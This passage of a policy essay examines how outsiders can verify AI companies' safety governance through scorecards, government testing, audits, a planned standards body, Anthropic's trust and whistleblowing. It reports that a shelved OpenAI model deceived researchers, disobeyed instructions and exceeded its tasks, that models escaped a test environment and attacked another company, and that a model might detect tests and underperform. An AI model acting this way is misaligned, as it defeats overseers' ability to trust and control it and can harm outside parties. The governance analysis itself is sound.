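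Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 per cent, while the other companies averaged about 40 per cent. The forum publishes technical reports partly meant to help companies meet voluntary commitments. Its members may be more careful than other companies, or they may have more staff to write documents. Companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher than those that signed that September, which resembles the pattern among early adopters of executive pay plans. But Inflection, the only July signatory outside the forum, scored 37 per cent, so signing early may not explain much by itself.

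### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is newer and broader. Its July edition graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five of them returned. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on the subjects they knew best, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. Their names are public, but their individual grades are confidential.

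The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said when the index came out that "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Readers can partly correct for this stance because the institute also published the evidence it gave the panel.

The table shows how the six signatories of the 2026 White House accord did on both scorecards. The index's overall score runs from 0 to 4.3, and a C is worth 2.0.

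| Company | 2023 commitments | Index, overall | Index, governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 2.28 | C |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 2.66 | B |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the index) | 76.7% | 2.01 | C− |
| Meta | 66.7% | 1.32 | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50.0% | Not graded | Not graded |
| xAI/SpaceX | Did not sign | 0.65 | F |

Three of the four indicators in the last column concern whistleblowing: how much of its policy a company publishes, how good the policy is, and whether staff seem able to use it safely. The fourth covers the company's legal structure and mandate. The whistleblowing indicators are useful because a member of staff may be the first person to tell outsiders that a committee has stopped meeting. But the column doesn't grade safety committees, since none of its indicators measures how often a safety body met, what it read or whether the company followed its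 advice.

The panel's only evidence on Google DeepMind's structure was a single line identifying it as a for-profit company that is part of Google. The panel had much more on Anthropic, including how the Long-Term Benefit Trust gains the power to choose a majority of the company's directors, but nothing on how the trust had used its power over the board.

The panel learned more about the powers of internal safety bodies from the companies' safety frameworks, which it graded separately. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, the panel could not tell which internal body, if any, could stop a release against the wishes of executives. Meta's framework gives its board no power over release decisions. Meta also told the Future of Life Institute that it was writing a procedure for staff to report AI risks to an "internal governance function" and two named officers.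 Meta therefore seems to have some kind of internal safety body, though its members and powers are unclear.

The index does include some evidence of conduct. Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but the panel marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising it, and for other cases of suppressing dissent. The panel could do this only because the cases had become public. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted that no retaliation had been reported. This could mean that staff were treated well or that nobody had dared to complain.

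The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true. It also finds it hard to tell whether a company that discloses little is doing little.

A company could have a safety committee that meets every week and has blocked two releases, yet publish nothing about it. That company would probably score lower on both scorecards than a competitor that publishes a twenty-page charter for a committee that never meets. Evidence from a journalist or former employee might eventually correct the index, but Wang and colleagues excluded such evidence for fairness, so that every company controlled what it was judged on.

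Scorecards are better at detecting when a company withdraws a promise. The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models came close to certain danger levels. Anyone can check this by comparing the old and new versions of a policy, provided the company published both.

### Government tests of models

Government testers with access to a model can check its capabilities themselves instead of relying on the company's claims. By the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly documented agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. The institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department.

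In the summer of 2026, the government began to affect when companies released their models. In June, days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. Later that month, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a limited group of partners. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, report that it did so at the government's request, so that officials could assess the model's capabilities. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, about two weeks later.

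If a tester gets a model to break into a computer system, that is strong evidence that this version can do it. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that it can't, because someone with better tools or more time might succeed, or the model might have detected the test and performed below its ability. The company may also change the model after the test, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5.

Tests of a model reveal very little about the company committee responsible for reviewing it. If government testers find no serious danger, the committee may have spent a month on the model or never discussed it. If they do find one, the committee may have missed it, accepted it, or objected and been overruled.

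Government testing can even make a company's safety committee harder to judge. OpenAI limited the GPT-5.6 preview because the government asked, so the two-week delay is no evidence of what OpenAI's own safety bodies would have done. Outsiders might otherwise reasonably take such an expensive delay as a sign that someone inside the company had insisted on caution. The order to suspend Fable 5 shows that officials disagreed with Anthropic's decision to release it, but not which of them was right or how Anthropic had reached its decision.

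Government tests would reveal more about a committee if the company recorded the committee's assessment before the tests. Suppose a committee concludes that each of ten models is poor at hacking, and government testers then find that four of them are good at it. The committee is either getting bad information or ignoring good information. Officials could keep the tests secret and still publish how often the two assessments differed. Outsiders can't make this comparison today because the government's hacking benchmarks are classified and they can't see what the committees concluded.

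### Reviewers inside the companies

The special access that companies give outsiders is usually to a model. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic reserves deeper access for very few partners, who test models before release, and Meta let outside evaluators try several versions of its Muse Spark model early. These evaluators learn a good deal about the model but don't normally see the minutes of the meeting that approved it.

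The independence of outside testers is also uncertain. The index's panel found that Google DeepMind and OpenAI paid their outside testers, and that other companies disclosed little about whether testers were free to publish. Almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its own safety tests. Only OpenAI disclosed the timing of outside testing relative to its internal use of a model, saying that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Testing that finishes this late can't prevent accidents during that period.

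Some reviewers have examined more than a company's AI models. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published criticisms of OpenAI's internal monitoring after getting deep access to it. A company could give a reviewer similar access to its safety committee's documents.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes outside audits of frontier developers, has proposed four assurance levels for these audits. At the lowest level, auditors examine specific systems for a limited time. At the highest, they check continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. A shared scale would make companies' announcements easier to compare, since "we have an external auditor" could describe any of the four levels. But the levels measure only how thorough an audit is, so an auditor could spend a year examining a company's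 computer security at a high level of assurance without checking whether its safety committee meets.

A review of whether a company followed its own safety framework would come closer to answering that question. In its framework, Anthropic promises outside reviews of its compliance with its procedures and of its risk reports. The index's panel gave Anthropic credit for this, although one reviewer wrote that it had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". The two assessments are compatible, because Anthropic could have promised a review that hasn't happened yet, and a reviewer could also doubt that a particular review was independent.

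A compliance review suits a confidential committee quite well because the reviewer can check that the right people received a risk report before a release, and had time to read it, without revealing its contents to the public. But such reviews have two weaknesses.

Many frameworks are so vague that it is hard to tell whether a company has broken them. For example, a framework might require extra safeguards if a model gives "significant" help to someone building a weapon. If the company decides that the help was only moderate, an auditor can confirm that it considered the question but can't easily say that its answer broke the rule. If the framework instead required safeguards whenever the model let 20 per cent more novices complete a certain task, the auditor could check the numbers. The index's reviewers found that thresholds like this were rare.

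Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. A company that failed to meet a requirement in March could drop it in April and pass an audit in June, unless the auditor applied the version in force in March. Any published finding should therefore state which version of the framework was used and the dates covered.

Some audits may soon be compulsory. The Future of Life Institute reports that an Illinois law, SB 315, requires independent audits. The institute's panel warned that laws like this will matter only if officials enforce them rigorously.

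### The auditors due by 31 December

As of early December 2026, none of the White House accord's signatories appears to have announced its auditor. The White House's list of deadlines, as Stan reproduces it, doesn't name any auditors or specify the qualifications they need.

Each company selects its own auditor and presumably pays the fee, as the polluting factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. AI auditors may be more honest than the factories' auditors were, but nobody is responsible for repeating the AI audits.

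It is less clear what the auditors will see. The "critical areas" that companies must monitor were still not fully defined in December, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Semafor. A company could therefore hire an auditor before anyone has decided what the auditor should examine, or negotiate a narrow contract and still meet the deadline.

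The accord also has the auditor check the controls and report to the board committee, but nobody checks the committee, and better auditors would not change that. Even a thorough and honest audit might find that a company's monitoring system misses half of all incidents without revealing whether the directors read the finding or acted on it. To find that out, the auditor would need a second task, such as returning after six months to see which of its recommendations the company had carried out.

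The companies have not promised to publish even a summary of the auditor's report. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies publish a report within, for example, six months of making a commitment, explaining what they had done about each part of it. They also wanted it to be clear whether a company had changed anything because of the commitment. On a six-month timetable, the signatories of the September accord would report by the end of March 2027.

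If a signatory named its auditor, outsiders could check whether the auditor also sells it consulting, employs its former staff, or has any experience with AI. A signatory that announces only that it has "engaged an independent auditor" withholds this information for no obvious security reason.

### The standards body that three companies are planning

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning an organisation that could set rules for such auditors. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that the three were working on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Its working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

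Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted the government involved in their planned standards body. Demis Hassabis proposed an American standards body in July, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). The White House considered partnering with the industry and drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. This account comes from 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a detailed Chinese summary of The Information's reporting.

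As planned, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out what companies must do to keep their earlier voluntary promises, and set qualifications for auditors. The last two would be improvements. Much of the difficulty in scoring the 2023 commitments came from vague wording, which led two careful researchers to disagree on a quarter of their decisions. The incident rules could also give outsiders a fuller count of near misses if companies had to report them publicly, not only to SAFA.

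The next table asks the same questions of the accord's auditors and SAFA.

| Question | The accord's auditors | SAFA |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects them? | The company under audit | The three founding companies are discussing who should lead it |
| Who pays? | Presumably the company under audit | Not reported |
| What will they see? | Safety controls, in areas not yet fully defined | Undecided, including whether SAFA will test models itself |
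| What will they publish? | Nothing is required | Not reported |
| Who had been appointed by early December 2026? | Nobody, as far as is publicly known | Nobody, as far as is publicly known |

金融界 reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, about becoming chief executive. Other possible leaders include Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden, former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and the researcher Paul Christiano were under discussion as scientific advisers. 李 cautions that nobody had formally approached some of these people, and that some may no longer be candidates.

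Barnes and Christiano are well qualified, but each would have a conflict of interest to manage. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls one of the companies that SAFA would oversee. METR, which Barnes founded, might want SAFA to approve it as an auditor. Outsiders can raise these conflicts now only because the names leaked. Publishing the membership of DeepMind's ethics board would likewise have exposed its conflicts.

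The companies are modeling SAFA on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). SAFA would have less authority than FINRA. FINRA is also a private body, but a federal agency supervises it, and most firms that sell securities to the public have to join. FINRA can fine these firms or expel them from the business, whereas a frontier developer that left SAFA could keep selling its models.

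SAFA may also miss some of the companies that most need checking. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside its first round of assessments, though they could come under its standards later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry also worry that SAFA's founders could use its standards to keep competitors out. Publishing the standards and the reasons for them would help outsiders judge whether that was happening.

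One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that a new organisation would solve the problem, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes create one in response to public worry. The same three companies helped found the forum in 2023, also to work on safety and standards. SAFA would have to do something the forum does not, and refusing to approve an auditor would be a fairly clear example. SAFA could get its first chance early, since the accord's signatories will probably hire their auditors before it sets any qualifications, and some of those auditors may not meet them.

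## Which actions by AI companies have been costly enough to count as evidence?

Until the accord's auditors start work, outsiders can judge AI companies by what they have already given up for safety. Under the separation condition, a sacrifice is evidence that a company cares about safety only to the extent that a careless company would have been less likely to make it than a careful one.

### The model OpenAI shelved

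OpenAI had planned to launch a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September, the day before the White House accord, the company confirmed that it would not release the model because Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites The Wall Street Journal's reporting that, in the tests, the model didn't follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

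In OpenAI's favour, it had already paid to train the model and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, which is a selling point. It could have released the model with a warning and promised a fix.

But the decision probably cost OpenAI less than it seems. The company had plenty to sell, since it had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna only the week before. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed in November. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure, and another incident could have been very expensive. Its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and in late September it disclosed another escape from a test environment and paused training for the second time in three months, according to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026).

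Outsiders will also find it hard to tell whether OpenAI shelved the model for safety or for quality, because the defects affected both. A business that lets an AI agent handle its email and accounts doesn't want one that lies about its work or opens apps without permission, so a company that cared only about profit might have shelved the model too. Suppose that, in OpenAI's position, 80 per cent of careful companies and 50 per cent of careless ones would have done so. An outsider who started at 50 per cent confidence that OpenAI was careful should then move to about 62 per cent.

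Shelving a model that customers would have wanted would be much better evidence, such as an obedient and reliable model that might also help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. Most of that harm would fall on people who never bought the product, so a careless company would have less reason to hold the model back.

Outsiders can learn even less from the decision about OpenAI's safety bodies. Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to release it, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. Any of them could have been responsible for stopping GPT-6.1 Astra. If the committee overruled an executive who wanted to launch, that would be strong evidence that it has real power, but if the researchers and executives all agreed that the model was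 a failure, the committee may not have had to act.

### The trust that elects most of Anthropic's board

Anthropic has given up some control over its own board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as five people with no financial stake in the company who can choose and remove a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. The trust now has the right to fill four of the seven seats.

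The trust's members are public. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists four trustees as of 21 October 2026: Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative (chair); Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security; former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke; and Stubbs. The fifth seat was vacant.

The best argument for treating the trust as evidence is that its directors, as a majority, could dismiss the chief executive. Founders who planned to ignore safety would take a serious risk by giving outsiders that power.

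Much of the trust's power, however, came from investors. Dario Amodei owns only about 2 per cent of Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. In an ordinary company, founders with such small stakes would expect investors to choose most of the board. Founders who cared little about safety but feared losing control to investors might therefore also want a trust, especially if they helped select the first trustees, as Anthropic's founders did.

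The arrangement became much clearer when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, which in the United States requires filing a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes the division of votes as follows.

| Holder | Class of share | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | T | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
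| A company owned by the seven founders | F | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| Employees other than the founders | E | Votes only on certain limited matters |
| Public shareholders | A | One vote per share on general matters |

Reporters had already learned that the founders would get extra votes, but the filing gave the percentage and many of the rules. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that if most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their votes will generally follow those of the Class A shareholders. According to the filing, the trust also has no authority over daily management or strategy. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report, adds that directors will serve staggered three-year terms once most of the founders have gone, which makes a takeover harder.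 The two members of the board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

Outsiders had wondered for years how easily someone could change or abolish the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by people who helped design the trust, said that a supermajority of stockholders could change it and that the required supermajority would grow over time. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. Just before the filing, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), noted that the company's charter required the trust's consent to convert its special share into ordinary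 stock. Loops inferred that any way of dismantling the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If that is right, the arrangement has the same weakness that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, when staff with no formal vote threatened to leave unless Sam Altman returned. Anthropic's staff would have a vote they could use to support a popular founder against the trustees. But they could also refuse to support the founders, so the trust would be harder to remove than if the founders could act alone.

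Jay Kreps, a director elected by the trust, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not filled the seat by 7 October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, and loops found that Anthropic's chief executive could normally break a tie. For more than four months, the trust had the right to appoint a majority of the board but had not done so. It may have been looking for a good candidate, but outsiders who knew only its formal powers would have overestimated its influence.

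The other event involved Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge who became a trustee in January, as Anthropic (2026) announced. He left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. A trustee who hopes for an executive job has a reason to stay on good terms with the executives, though there may have been nothing improper about this move. The Global Network Initiative makes its assessors wait a year before joining a company they assessed. A careful company could adopt a similar rule for trustees with little difficulty.

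The trust is therefore fairly good evidence that ordinary investors can't easily force Anthropic to put profit first, but much weaker evidence that anyone can stop the founders. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that executives defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors test whether the authority to pause a release still holds after the company misses a revenue target. Anthropic only began trading on 19 November, so there has been little time for such a test.

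### A critic on OpenAI's safety committee

In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, joined the board of OpenAI's controlling foundation and its Safety and Security Committee. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Because a state official is a party to the agreement, OpenAI can't withdraw this power as easily as it could rewrite an internal policy.

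Appointing Christiano was risky for a company that wanted reassuring publicity. Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) gives an overall risk of 4 per cent over the next year, and 15 per cent over the next three, that AI capabilities accelerate so fast that people permanently lose control of AI systems. The new director also wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. If a director with those views resigned in protest, the news would do OpenAI real damage, and such a resignation would be more likely if the company were careless.

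A careless company might still take the risk, because it would benefit from Christiano's reputation immediately and might hope that one director could be outvoted or kept poorly informed. Christiano attends the commercial company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. The appointment will become better evidence if Christiano stays for several years, sees the important decisions and remains free to object in public.

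Christiano asked outsiders not to treat the appointment as an endorsement, and wrote that they should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, OpenAI deserves little credit for the appointment. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra less than three weeks later, but no public evidence connects the two events.

### What a false safety claim could cost

A specific safety claim can bind a company if someone can sue or fine the company when the claim is false. How strongly it binds depends on the size of the penalty and how likely the company is to face it.

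California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, how they manage those risks, or whether they are following the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, although an executive order can't itself repeal a state law.

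The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies anywhere in the country that deceive consumers. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order against repeating the conduct and then seek a penalty for each breach, up to $53,088 in 2025. The total can be very large if the commission counts every affected user. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of breaking an earlier order on privacy. In October 2026 the commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). A subpoena is a demand for evidence and doesn't mean the commission has found that either company did wrong.

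Companies face the largest potential losses under federal securities law. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement was false or misleading about something important to investors, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. They can recover their losses up to the offering price, unless the company shows that something else caused the share price to fall. If a company sold $50 billion of shares and the price dropped by 20 per cent when investors learned that a safety claim was false, the buyers could claim up to $10 billion.

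Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. The table compares the penalties with that figure.

| Law | Possible cost of a false safety claim | Time Anthropic takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | About 8 minutes |
| FTC Act, first offence | Usually an order, with no fine | None |
| FTC Act, breach of an order | Up to $53,088 per breach | About 25 seconds |
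| Securities Act, in the example above | $10 billion | About 55 days |

A penalty of $1 million is too small to deter a company this size, although a finding by the attorney general could hurt its reputation much more than the fine would. Securities law could impose a serious cost, but it protects investors, so people harmed by a model would need a different kind of lawsuit. Even investors would have no losses to recover if a safety committee never met but they didn't value the shares any less as a result.

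The SEC doesn't check safety claims before an offering. Anthropic's prospectus carries the standard warning that no regulator has judged its accuracy.

Companies can also reduce their legal risk by promising less. Anthropic describes the trust as "an independent body" on its website, but only as "intended to operate as an independent body" in its prospectus. The difference shows which wording the company was willing to use in a document that investors can sue over. It doesn't show that the trust lacks independence, because lawyers routinely hedge prospectuses. Mowshowitz also found that the prospectus played down Anthropic's willingness to accept real costs for safety. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) concluded that the filing left the company "wiggle room".

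An outsider should therefore give more weight to a plain factual claim in a prospectus than to the same claim in a blog post. A statement like "The committee met nine times last year" would be easy to disprove in court if it were false, unlike "We are committed to strong oversight."

### Employees who can contradict the company

Someone still has to discover a false claim, and employees are often best placed to do it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent of them, more than auditors (10 per cent) or the SEC (7 per cent). The media and regulators outside the financial markets each exposed 13 per cent.

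Financial rewards made employees more likely to expose fraud. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can claim part of the money the government recovers, employees uncovered 41 per cent of the cases, compared with 14 per cent in industries without such rewards. Of the employees whose names became public, 82 per cent said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost significant responsibilities. The study included only frauds that somebody discovered, so it can't show how many employees knew of a fraud and kept quiet.

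Letting employees speak comes close to meeting the separation condition, because staff could expose a careless company, while a careful one would face only the occasional unfair complaint. Some confidentiality is reasonable, since leaked model weights or security details could help a thief, but a ban on criticising the company is much harder to justify.

AI companies have been slow to let their staff speak freely. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the requirement, but its decision is weak evidence that it cares about safety because it acted under public pressure. The following month, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements still kept them from voicing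 concerns. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks they feared were legal, according to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*. OpenAI replied that staff could use an anonymous hotline, question the board and go to the Safety and Security Committee.

OpenAI's executives brushed aside warnings before its models hacked other organisations, which shows what such channels can miss. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed the warnings. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a fuller summary in Chinese, explains that the two were worried about poor monitoring during tests of the newest models, while executives wanted to release the models on time. OpenAI responded that it takes every safety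 report seriously, has dedicated channels for concerns and has since slowed some of its research.

The employees evidently could reach the people in charge, but had no way to make them act or to take the warning to someone who could. If OpenAI's rules had required such a warning to go automatically to the Safety and Security Committee, the executives could not have settled the matter themselves.

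OpenAI's treatment of its critics is harder to judge. Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reports that three fired employees said the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. Both could be true, since an employee who has given up on internal channels may share confidential information to prove a point. But some employees who see three outspoken colleagues lose their jobs will keep quiet, whatever the reason for the firings. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who once led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and then criticised the company in The Atlantic, writing that it "has thrived by trial and error". His essay shows that a former employee can speak publicly, but it is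 little evidence of how safe it is for people who want to stay.

SB 53 now gives some employees more protection. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel for reporting serious dangers, give the person who made a report monthly updates on their response, and pass reports to directors at least every quarter. But much of the law's protection against retaliation covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who found a problem might not qualify. The law also offers no reward for reporting.

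Because Anthropic is listed on the stock market, federal law protects employees who report suspected fraud against its shareholders. The SEC can also pay a whistleblower 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in a case with penalties above $1 million. These provisions would cover a report that Anthropic had lied to investors about its safety committee, but not a report that the committee had honestly approved a dangerous model. Many employees own shares, so they could lose far more from a scandal than they would gain from a reward.

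### Safety frameworks that companies rewrote

Frontier developers' safety frameworks contain some of their most demanding promises. The companies have also changed these promises when they became inconvenient.

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | Reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic | Excluded some sophisticated insiders from the threats that its security for more dangerous models had to withstand |
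| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its pledge to stop training more capable models on its own if it could not make them safe enough |

Each change has respectable arguments behind it. OpenAI attached conditions to its exception, including that it would first check that any relaxation would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would announce it publicly. It may be unrealistic to expect any company to stop a determined senior engineer from stealing a model. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time in February 2026 that the company would not help anyone by stopping training while competitors carried on. The first frameworks date from 2023, when developers knew much less about which tests and safeguards would work, and a company that never revised its rules would end up following bad ones.

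The timing of the second change is harder to defend. On 22 May 2025, eight days after revising the security standard, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. The company had made this promise less than two years earlier and loosened it when it became difficult to keep. Anthropic's policy at the time required the board to consult the trust about changes, but the revised policy did not record what the trustees advised, so outsiders can't tell whether they objected.

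A promise binds a company only if breaking it would hurt the company more than keeping it. If keeping a promise would delay a model by two months and cost $2 billion, but breaking it would bring a $5 billion penalty, the company would keep it. But if the company could first rewrite the promise and face only a week of bad press, it would probably do that, however large the penalty. A careless company could therefore sign the same promise, knowing it would never have to pay the penalty.

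SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework, but allows it to weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Outsiders at least learn of the change and can compare the reasons with the company's release schedule. A company that wanted its framework to count as a costly signal could also promise, in a contract that someone else can enforce, not to apply weaker rules to models already in training. It could then correct a bad rule for future models, but would have to follow the original rule for a model already in training, even if that rule had become inconvenient.

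## Which parts of a safety body can stay secret, and how can the rest be verified?

A company can give five respectable reasons for keeping its safety body confidential. The table shows whether each reason justifies each of the six layers of secrecy.

| Reason for secrecy | Existence | Mandate | Powers | Members | Proceedings | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting members from pressure | No | No | No | Yes | Who voted which way | No |
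| Candid debate | No | No | No | No | Who said what | No |
| Dangerous technical detail | No | No | No | No | Yes | Some of the reasons |
| Security | No | No | No | Sometimes | Yes | Until the company fixes the weakness |
| Trade secrets | No | No | No | No | Yes | Until release |

Members may face pressure if the public knows who they are. Google's employees petitioned against one member of its external council within days of learning the names, and a member who held back a popular product could expect abuse from its users. But secrecy protects members only from outsiders, and the company, which knows who they are, has the strongest motive to pressure them. Strict rules on removal protect members from the company, and it can publish those rules without naming anyone.

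Debate is more candid when people can raise a half-formed worry and then drop it. James Madison thought secrecy was critical to the success of the convention that wrote the US Constitution in 1787, as Meade and Stasavage recount in *The cost of central bank transparency*. The need for candor is a reason to hide who said what, but not to hide what the meeting concluded.

Some technical details should probably stay secret permanently, such as how a tester got a model to help design a pathogen. The rules for handling such details are much less sensitive. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues expected that most AI companies had an unpublished policy on dangerous information, but the research organisation Conjecture had published its own. A company can also disclose that its committee objected to a model over biological risks without explaining what the model could do.

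Security and trade secrets mostly justify delaying disclosure. A company can withhold details in the minutes about a hole in a model's safeguards until it has fixed the hole, and details about a planned product until its release. Security can occasionally justify withholding members' names too, if a foreign intelligence service might target those who see sensitive material.

None of the five reasons supports hiding that a body exists, what it is for or what it can do. Publishing a detailed mandate might reveal a secret project, but the company could describe that part in general terms.

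### Secret boards in drug trials

In many drug trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the new drug. A data monitoring committee, usually a few outside doctors and statisticians, compares the results for each group during the trial to check whether the drug is killing people. It meets in closed session because a leak could lead patients to drop out or tempt the company to change the trial in its own favour. The FDA's 2006 guidance recommends a written charter, rules on conflicts of interest, and keeping the company out of the closed sessions. The committee advises the company to continue, change or stop the trial, generally without revealing the figures unless it has to.

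In December 2006, the committee monitoring a trial of Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib reported that 82 patients taking the drug had died, compared with 51 in the other group. Pfizer stopped the trial at once, although it had spent around $800 million on the drug and its chief executive had praised it to investors two days earlier. Outsiders had not heard the committee's discussions, but they could see that Pfizer had given up a product it badly wanted because of the committee's advice.

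AI companies could copy a drug-trial committee's charter, conflict rules and closed sessions, but it would be harder to copy the conditions that make its secrecy acceptable. During a trial, the drug company can't see the results, so it can't pressure the committee over them, whereas an AI company's executives may see test results before the committee does. A trial committee also answers a fairly narrow question, often using a numerical stopping rule set in advance by its charter. Its secrecy ends with the trial, when a regulator can examine the data and the published report often names the committee's members. An AI safety committee has no such natural end point, so the company has to choose when the secrecy ends.

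### What happened when the Federal Reserve published its debates

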